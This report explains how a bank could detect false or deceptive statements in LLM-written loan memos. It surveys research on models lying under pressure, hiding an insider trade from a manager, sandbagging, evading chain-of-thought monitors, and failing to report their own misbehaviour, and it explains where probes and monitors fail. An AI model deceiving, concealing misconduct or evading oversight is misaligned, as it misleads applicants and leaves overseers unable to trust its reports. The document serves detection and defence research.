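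Suppose the bank has a standing instruction that the model must blame every refusal on income. The model recommends refusal because of the debt figures but writes "unstable income". This output is deceptive even though the aim came from the bank, and the bank can't blame the technology. Such instructions can have a large effect. In Shkolnikov's trading scenario, giving the models an explicit tactic for hiding the tip raised their preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to hide it.

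**Role-play.** A bank trains new officers with a chatbot that plays an applicant and invents a salary. The trainees know that the applicant is fictional, so they form no false belief and the output isn't deceptive. If somebody pastes the text into a real file, it becomes misleading, but the person who pasted it is at fault.

### Models that contradict what they otherwise treat as true

Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts and honest if its statement matches its belief, so it can be one without the other.

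Each of the 1,500 examples pairs neutral questions about a fact with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by an earlier false answer. In another, the operator's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something different, much like the bank's order to blame income.

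MASK uses a second LLM to work out what each answer asserts, and a program then compares that statement with the model's belief. The results matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The models also often evaded the question, which MASK doesn't count as lying, so none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Evasion is still a problem for a lender, because a notice refusing a loan has to be specific.

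As a check, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time, which suggests that most of these falsehoods were not due to simple ignorance. However, MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and doesn't test for it, and many prompts more or less ask for the falsehood. The rates show how readily early-2025 models gave way to such pressure, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would lie in an ordinary loan memo.

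In an influential earlier study from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a simulated firm. GPT-4 received an inside tip about a merger, traded on it and then hid the tip from its manager, without having been told to lie. According to Shkolnikov, the instructions strongly affected how often it made the trade. Shkolnikov also points out that the researchers supplied both the role and the pressure to perform, so GPT-4 may only have been continuing the story.

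*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario on seven open models, combining four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of runs, they traded, hid the tip and kept up the deception when the manager questioned them directly. For teams of three agents, the figures were 68.2% and 62.2%. Single agents therefore sustained the deception in about 88% of the runs in which they traded, and teams in about 91%. Working in a team mainly made the improper trade more likely and had little effect on whether sustained deception followed.

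Those seven models, which include Llama 3.1, are much less capable than those a bank could rent in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on everyday tasks such as shopping, email and payments, and found few deceptive reports from GPT-6 Astra, none from Claude Opus 5 and the most from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of model clearly matters, though here too an LLM judged which reports were deceptive.

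### What a hallucination rate measures

Published hallucination rates are easy to misread. The firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions, and the current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The formula is

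hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers and shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct one, so it measures the tendency to guess.

At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, would then be 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. A model that got 30% right, 14% wrong and declined the rest would have a rate of only 20%, despite giving more wrong answers.

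The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
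| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

*Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report from Huxiu, counted the rise from Argon's 4% to Carbon's 11% as a drawback of the newer model. Carbon's rate is also 4% at medium effort, so a bank should ask which effort setting a quoted figure refers to.

A buyer should ask which test produced a quoted hallucination rate, because a supplier could quote either 2% or 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model's rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised its own figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%.

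None of these rates predicts how many loan memos will contain a false statement. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, whereas the applicant's income is in the file. The test is still relevant to the memo's general claims, such as how often contract workers default, because the model may be drawing those from memory. If it guesses at such a claim, the output is hard to classify as mistaken or deceptive. The model may have no settled belief to contradict, in which case it isn't lying, but stating the guess without qualification gives the officer a false impression of how much it knows.

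### Why the bank needs to know which it was

A false reason misleads the applicant equally whether it is a mistake or a deception. The difference may affect the bank's liability, because Regulation B excuses an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. It is unclear whether a hallucinated reason would qualify, but a false reason that the bank ordered would not. The difference also matters to the people who have to find and fix the fault.

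A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. Methods such as semantic entropy try to detect guessing by measuring how far repeated answers differ in meaning. They can miss a deceptive output because a model under steady pressure may repeat the same falsehood every time. To catch that falsehood, the bank has to compare the memo with the file, with the model's neutral answers or, where it has access, with the model's activations. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers its tests for hallucinations and for deceptive interactions with users under different headings.

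The bank can reduce mistakes by supplying better documents, calculating the figures with ordinary software and letting the model answer "not enough information". A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes, but at least in early 2025, choosing one did not solve the problem of lying. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

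When an output is deceptive, the bank should first look for the source of the pressure on the model, such as an instruction to justify refusals or an officer's opinion in the prompt. Suppliers can also train models to be more honest. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none about trading, and the share of team runs with sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%. A further stage of training cut it from 80% to 3% in one of the hardest conditions, where the team faced a threat to its existence but was instructed to act ethically.

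A supervisor would also want to know whether most of the errors hurt the applicant. If 100 memos contain a false statement about income and 52 of those statements hurt the applicant, random error is a likely explanation. If 95 do, the supervisor should ask what in the prompt or the training favors rejecting applicants. Even 95 wouldn't prove deception, because the model may be missing deposits when it adds up irregular pay.

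## Detecting false and deceptive statements from the text alone

A bank that rents an LLM can read the memo the model writes but not the activations behind it. Some suppliers also return the probability of each token or the chain of thought. The bank can ask a question repeatedly, which mostly exposes mistakes, or cross-examine the model, which mostly exposes lies. It can also compare the memo with the file or have a second model read the first model's reasoning.

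### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned a guessing model's tendency to change its answers into a score:

1. Ask the model the same question several times with sampling switched on. They used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges.
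3. Find the share *p* of the answers that falls in each group, and calculate

entropy = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Suppose the bank asks a model ten times for the applicant's average monthly income. Six answers give $3,100, three give $2,400 and one gives $2,750. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if they all differed. The bank could have staff check any figure with an entropy above a threshold such as 0.5.

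For a whole memo, software splits the text into claims and, for each one, writes questions that the claim would answer. The model then answers those questions, and the score shows whether the new answers agree with the claim.

A score of 0 shows only that the model is consistent. If it answers $2,400 all ten times, the entropy is 0, whether it misreads the statements in the same way each time or follows an instruction to understate income. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, excluding lies and mistakes that the model learned in training. Semantic entropy therefore catches some mistakes but can't detect consistent deception.

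The researchers measured the accuracy of semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning and treated every change of wording as a disagreement. The models were small by today's standards. They were also tested without the passages that contained the answers, because they made too few errors to study when they had them, whereas a bank gives its model the whole file.

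Results on newer models and financial material are much worse. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US bank BNY, compared 13 methods on seven sets of questions. One set used invented financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures. When a model got one of these questions wrong, its answers all fell into a single group 99% of the time, so the entropy was 0. The table gives AUROC on GPT-5.4 for the three sets closest to a bank's work.

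| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Part of the failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped answers. They used a numerical measure of similarity instead of mutual implication, and two sentences that differ by one digit can score as nearly identical. The "graded similarity" column supports this, because that method keeps the small differences between answers and does far better on the summaries and cheques.

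TopK and CoCoA also use token probabilities, so they work only if the supplier returns them. TopK adds the model's average uncertainty about its tokens to the variation in its confidence from one answer to the next. CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about one answer by how much that answer differs in meaning from the others, so its score too falls close to zero when every answer says the same thing. No method performed best on every dataset, and the best method on each was statistically hard to distinguish from at least one other method.

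A trained classifier that combined both kinds of signal led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, but to train one, a bank would need a few hundred of its own outputs already marked right or wrong. Even the token signals miss errors that a model makes confidently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) targets these cases and reports an AUROC more than 13% higher on average where semantic entropy is confident, but the method needs numbers from inside the model.

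A bank also has to decide how many false alarms it can handle. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that a detector wrongly flags. When Pawar and colleagues let this rate rise from 5% to 15%, the detectors caught many more errors on the cheques but very few more on the financial summaries, so extra reviewers to check the added flags would have helped little with the summaries.

### Checking each claim against the file

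Comparing the memo with the bank statements should expose a false claim however often the model repeats it. The usual method splits the memo into claims, finds the relevant passage for each one, and has an LLM label the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. If the memo gives the income as $2,400 and the statements show $3,100, the LLM should label the claim as contradicted. This check doesn't show whether a false claim is a mistake or a lie.

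In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) checked each claim in the answers of eight systems that look up legal texts before responding. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or didn't support. They cite an earlier study of legal research tools that found errors in about one query in six.

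Long answers are more likely to contain an error simply because they contain more claims. On questions about the GDPR, a GPT-5 system got only 1.5% of its claims wrong, but it made about 18 claims per answer, and 20% of its answers contained an error. A one-page loan memo could easily contain as many claims.

The 8% figure, which comes from the same GPT-5 system on French-language questions about civil law, may be too low. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count for that system, which includes only contradicted claims and comes to 16.6% of answers. The stricter count should be smaller, so the two figures probably come from different checking procedures.

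The tools used to check answers for errors also make errors. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested an LLM-based checker on 4,086 answers about US company filings. It missed 5.3% of false statements about regulation and 6.8% of wrong numbers, but 38.2% of errors in reasoning. It also caught small edits more reliably than answers that departed far from the truth, perhaps because a small edit leaves an obvious passage to compare.

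An improved version of the checker judged 95.6% of the answers correctly. A bank should ignore that number because the checker is instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank wouldn't have. Also, about 89% of the answers in the test were false, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored about 89%, which is better than the original checker's 80.2%.

False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in the citations of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors, taking an average of 15 steps per excerpt. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. The two percentages together imply that about six in ten flags were false alarms.

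The most encouraging figures from financial work come from *FinGround* (2026), which describes a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions about company filings. The checker had a false positive rate of 6.1% and missed 3.8% of the errors. The pilot had no control group. A miss counted only if an analyst noticed it, so the true miss rate is probably higher. More than half of the known misses were calculation errors, which are also the hardest for people to spot. This is another reason for the bank to calculate income and debt ratios with ordinary software. The analysts preferred a reference to an exact table cell, which they could verify in seconds, over a reference to a paragraph.

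A claim can cite a real source that doesn't support it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a real US appeals rule for a 30-day deadline but states the deadline too broadly. A checker that only confirms that the rule exists would pass this answer. Similarly, a memo could cite the right page of the bank statements for a conclusion that the page doesn't justify.

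The check also cannot test why the model recommended refusal. The statements show uneven income, so "unstable income" passes even if the debt caused the recommendation. A memo that leaves out the debt also passes, because every claim in it has support. The bank can check for omissions by listing the important facts in the file and looking for each one in the memo.

### Cross-examination with unrelated questions

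Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a lie detector that needs neither the file nor the truth about the disputed fact. It relies on a model that has just lied answering other questions differently from one that has just been honest:

1. After the suspect statement, ask one yes-or-no question that has nothing to do with it, and record the answer.
2. Return the conversation to the suspect statement and ask the next question, until the model has answered all 48.
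3. Turn the answers into ones and zeros, and put them into a formula that gives the probability of a lie.

Some of the questions are about lying, such as whether lying is ever wrong. Others ask about simple facts, and some have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The researchers set the weights in the formula using examples from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they told to lie in half the examples and be honest in the rest.

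When GPT-3.5 was told to lie, the detector separated its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, even on new topics, with an AUROC above 0.99. It did less well when the model lied without being told to. In role-plays where lying served a goal, such as a salesperson hiding a dog breed's health problems, AUROC fell to 0.76. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, although using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised it to 0.74. A loan memo written to tell an officer what they want to hear is much more like agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion than like lying on instruction.

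The detector flags lies but not mistakes. When false answers were attributed to an otherwise honest model, the estimated probability of a lie stayed low. This could help a bank that already knows a figure is wrong and wants to find out why. But the score also reflects how likely the model is to lie next, so a model instructed to lie can be flagged before it has said anything false, and a model that lies once and then returns to honesty can go undetected.

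Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the detector usually also worked on other models of the time, though it failed on one version of a small LLaMA model, with an AUROC of 0.46. Different settings also needed different thresholds. A bank should not reuse the 2023 weights on a model from late 2026. It would have to collect lies and honest answers from its own model, preferably about loan files, and refit the formula.

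### Censored models as a natural test

Most tests of lie detectors use models told or trained to lie for the experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, models that Chinese developers train to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they must have learned the facts. The researchers prepared 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against, and did most of the work with two Qwen3 models.

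They first tried to get the models to answer truthfully, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Two methods that need no access to a model's internals did best on the larger model, Qwen3-32B. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question raised the average score from 43 to 66. Dropping the usual chat format and giving the model plain text to continue raised the score to 63 and cut the share of answers containing a falsehood from 37% to 17%. Instructing the model to be completely honest raised the score only to 52.

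Both methods also worked on much larger models. The plain-text method raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to 83 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27 to 76. On the smaller Qwen3 model, the best method was further training on general examples of honesty, none about the censored subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the trained model's answers included 73% of the facts, up from 26%, but no method removed every falsehood.

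Some of these methods seem to work by weakening the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness also improved the answers. A bank could use the 16-example method on most rented models, but many suppliers don't accept text without the chat format.

Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. In one version, the model judged the answer as if another model had written it. In another, the researchers followed up by asking it to admit any inaccurate or biased statements. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, judged the same answers for comparison.

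| Detector | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: true answers flagged | Smaller model: false answers flagged | Smaller model: true answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Same model, judging "another model's" answer | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| Same model, asked to admit errors | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |

The censored models judged their own answers surprisingly well when they didn't have to acknowledge having given them. All three detectors scored slightly higher than they otherwise would have, because the researchers left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false. GPT-4.1 mini also had an advantage because it had supplied the facts.

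A bank can copy the second method cheaply by giving the file and the memo to the same LLM in a new conversation and asking it to judge the memo as a colleague's work. This should catch a lie, or a careless mistake that the model can detect on a second reading. It won't catch an error that the model makes both times, such as missing the same deposit.

Most alarms would still be false if lies were rare. Suppose 200 of the bank's 20,000 memos a year contain a lie, and the detector performs as it did on Qwen3-32B. It would catch about 160 of the 200 but also flag about 1,640 honest memos, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. That may be accurate enough to prompt a second look at a refusal, but not nearly accurate enough to treat a flagged memo as deceptive.

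### Confessions

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI published work on training LLMs to be honest through "confessions". Casademunt and colleagues place it among several projects that train a model to report its own deceptive behaviour. Confessions are aimed at deception rather than error, because a model can't admit to a mistake it doesn't recognise.

General honesty training did not make the censored models' confessions reliable. After it, the smaller model admitted to 76% of its false answers, up from 21%, but it also wrongly confessed to half of its true ones. Qwen3-32B became worse at telling its false answers from its true ones, and confessed to 55% of the true ones. Training can evidently make a model confess more often without teaching it when a confession is warranted. Casademunt and colleagues did not train the models specifically to detect lies, so training for that purpose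 may work better.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, studied a more demanding form of honesty, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour while still working. They gave four reasoning models a tool for alerting a human or another AI, and tested them for sycophancy, bias and cheating to earn a higher score. The models never reported their most serious misbehaviour, even when the researchers increased the pressure to use the tool.

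Whether a model admits to lying seems to depend heavily on the circumstances in which it is asked. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked whether it had just lied. By contrast, GPT-4o usually reported its own honesty correctly once Ren and colleagues had removed the pressure to misstate a fact. A bank that wants an honest admission should therefore ask when the instruction to justify refusals no longer applies. It should investigate if the model confesses, and give little weight to a denial.

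### Monitors that read the chain of thought

A monitor is usually a second LLM that reads what the first one wrote while working. In the loan case, it would receive the chain of thought, the memo and a description of what to look for, such as a plan to tell the officer something the file contradicts. It would score each memo, and a person would review those with high scores. If debt is decisive in the chain of thought but the memo gives income as the reason, the monitor can detect the mismatch. Checking the memo against the file can't reveal it, because both facts are in the file.

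Monitors can catch deception that the model mentions in its written reasoning, as well as mistakes that appear there, such as a deposit left out of a sum. They can do very well when a task forces the model to write out its reasoning, as METR's tests with hidden clues showed.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for a monitor to work. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must then notice the harmful behaviour, and must do better with the reasoning than it would with the model's actions alone. The hint experiments give researchers good reason to doubt the third condition, that the text reflects what the model computed.

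The outlook for monitoring models' reasoning has worsened within a year. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to grade whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the text contained everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models of October 2025 scored highly on both. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's definition of this as a decrease in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves.

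Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their newest models, although DeepMind still describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative.

A model can become harder to monitor without misbehaving more. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to, but was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The more immediate problem for a bank is that recommending for or against a $15,000 loan is easy for such a model, so it may not need to write out any reasoning for the monitor to read.

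Limited access also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor given only a supplier's summary of the chain of thought can't check what the summary leaves out. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the full text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. An ordinary bank would probably still have to rely on the supplier to run the monitor and report the results.

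The supplier also has to keep the monitor running. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said its monitoring system would probably have caught them but wasn't running at the time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the position paper that set out the research questions for this approach, warned that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it will prevent harm. For example, an accurate loan monitor doesn't protect the applicant if it raises the alarm after the bank has sent the notice.

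A bank that gets the model's full reasoning can measure how much it helps a monitor detect false reasons. It could take 200 old files, instruct the model to give a false reason for refusal in half of them, and run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the file and the memo. If the monitor catches 80 of the 100 false reasons with the reasoning and 30 without it, at the same rate of false alarms, the reasoning is worth paying for. The instruction may make the false reasons easier to spot, so the monitor will probably catch a smaller share of those the model gives without being told to.

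## Detecting deception from the model's activations

A monitor that reads only text can't detect a lie that leaves no trace there. But the model computes activations as it writes the memo, and a bank that runs an open model can record them. Researchers look for signs of deception in the activations using probes, which are small classifiers that add very little computation. A probe can be nearly perfect at detecting lies that resemble its training examples but worse than guessing on other kinds of lies.

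### Building a linear probe

The most common kind, a linear probe, takes five steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that contain the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". One text begins with an instruction to be honest, the other with an instruction to be deceptive.
2. Run the model on both and record the activation *h* of each token in the statement, at one chosen layer.
3. Find the weights *w* and the offset *b* that best separate the honest tokens from the deceptive ones.
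4. For a new output, calculate a score for each token and average the scores.
5. Do the same for a large set of harmless outputs, choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed, and flag any new output above it.

The score of a token is

score = *w*·*h* + *b* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)) turns it into a probability that the token came from a deceptive text. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

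average of −ln(probability given to the correct label) + *λ* × (*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

A token whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the average, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 adds 2.30. The second term discourages large weights. Without it, the probe could easily memorise its examples, because *h* may contain thousands of numbers while the training set may contain only a few hundred statements.

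Suppose *h* had only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The model writes "debts are modest", and the three tokens have activations of (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Their scores are −0.5, 1 and 2, which average 0.83. If the threshold is 0.7, which only 10 of 1,000 harmless outputs exceed, the probe flags the phrase. In a 400-token memo whose other scores average zero, the same three tokens would bring the memo's average to less than 0.01, and the probe would miss the lie. Some researchers avoid this problem by using the highest token score instead, but then one odd word can get a harmless output flagged.

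*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't use the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe trains on "The blue whale is the", for example, and has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

### The 2025 probe and its threshold

Most later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They trained a probe on simple facts, as described above, and tested it where a model deceived in pursuit of a goal. In one test the model hid an insider trade from its manager, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on such tests, which is surprisingly good given the probe's simple training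 data.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and applied the probe there. Moustafa and colleagues describe the reported performance as near-perfect.

The original probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent fault in the published code. The probe judges each response by its average score, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the harmless responses.

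Pooling gives long responses more weight. Suppose 980 harmless responses have 200 tokens each and low scores, while another 20 have five tokens each and high scores. Those 20 are 2% of the responses but contain only 0.05% of the tokens. A threshold that only 1% of tokens exceed could therefore flag all 20, when the intended number of false alarms was 10. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole responses, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The probe still ranked responses as well as before, and AUROC measures only ranking, so a bank should ask a supplier both what the AUROC was and how the threshold was set.

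### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, tests detectors on lies that differ in what the model lies about and why. Some of its models lie because a prompt tells them to, and others because of extra training. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the 2025 probe and the method of asking unrelated questions did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

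In July 2026, Moustafa and colleagues followed up by studying why probes fail. They added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the usual training data and tested seven kinds of probe on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model at two layers, one a fifth of the way through the model and the other two-thirds. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe that was trained on half of the same test and read the later layer after a follow-up question.

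| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 87% of the time. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples of that kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a fabrication and a denial made for safety reasons in opposite ways. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to associate cautious language with honesty.

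Neither more complex probes nor sparse autoencoder features brought a consistent improvement. The type of lie in the training data mattered. At the later layer, a probe trained on omissions did best on both hazardous-subject tests, and one trained on fabrications did best on the model's lies about itself. Training on all three types together never gave the best result. In the loan example, a probe trained on false statements might therefore miss a memo that leaves out the debt.

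The activations may still contain the information that the probes failed to detect. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other sets. AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny an insider trade, 0.706 when it reported on one, and 0.606 for sandbagging. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for a small group that would transfer better.

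Such groups exist. A probe still trained only on role-play, but using between 8 and 15 of the top 100 components, reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. But finding these groups took labelled examples from the new tests, which a bank facing an unfamiliar kind of lie wouldn't have. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had an LLM read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast looked general. That raised AUROC to 0.881 for the reports but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. The original probe had apparently mixed a general signal with quirks of its training set, and the LLM could partly separate them.

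The instructions in the training pairs matter more than the choice of layer. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts used. Across ten tests, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions separately for each test gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose them after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it.

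### Deception, falsehood or the topic

A probe separates whatever differed between its two sets of training texts, which may include more than deception. *Rift* (2026) tested a probe on a very small model, using lies and honest answers about geography, science and history. Every lie followed a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

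Other probes have had similar faults. Natarajan and colleagues cite work in which probes of the 2025 type flagged harmless fiction and role-play. Another probe, meant to detect dishonesty, seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A bank's training chatbot that plays an applicant with an invented salary could constantly set off such a probe without deceiving anyone.

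The paired design partly addresses this worry, because both texts contain the same statement and only the instruction changes, from being accurate to being inaccurate. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on 306 such pairs and applied them to censored Chinese models. On the smaller model, the probe identified false political answers nearly as well as asking the model to judge them, although its training data had nothing to do with China. The gap was wider on the larger model. A probe that had learned only a topic should not have transferred to these answers, so it had probably learned something about falsehood.

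Probes still have to distinguish deception from falsehood. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on lies that models were instructed to tell and on lies they told unprompted, then tested each probe on the other kind of lie. It also found that success at detecting deception didn't always go with success at controlling it. The direction used to detect a lie therefore need not be what produces it, and a high score doesn't explain why the model lied.

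The bank can check for itself what a probe has learned. It could collect 50 honest and 50 false memos about debt, and the same number of each about income. If honest memos about debt score as high as false ones, the probe is responding to the subject. The bank should also include honest refusals and honest approvals, because a probe trained mostly on false refusals might learn only to recognise a refusal.

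### AgentDecept and the problem of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues ran the newest test on realistic work, using probes on AgentDecept, their benchmark of everyday tasks. The runs they used for this test came from Gemini, a commercial model whose activations they could not access, so they fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. They trained separate probes to detect false statements, concealment and evasive wording, and gave each run the score of its highest-scoring token.

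The probe for false statements reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. At a false positive rate of 2%, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs (21 of 37). At 1%, it detected only 18.9% (7 of 37). A combination of all three probes did worse, with an AUROC of 0.943 and a detection rate of 35.9% at the 2% false positive rate. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much honest work, so it can be very high even when detection is poor at the thresholds a firm could use in practice.

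Replaying transcripts would suit a bank that rents its LLM, because the method needs only the text and an open model. But the activations then come from the open model processing the transcript, not from the commercial model that wrote it. If the commercial model internally represented a statement as false and nothing in the transcript showed it, GLM's activations might not reveal it either. The method is closer to the text monitors of the previous section than to examining the commercial model's own activations.

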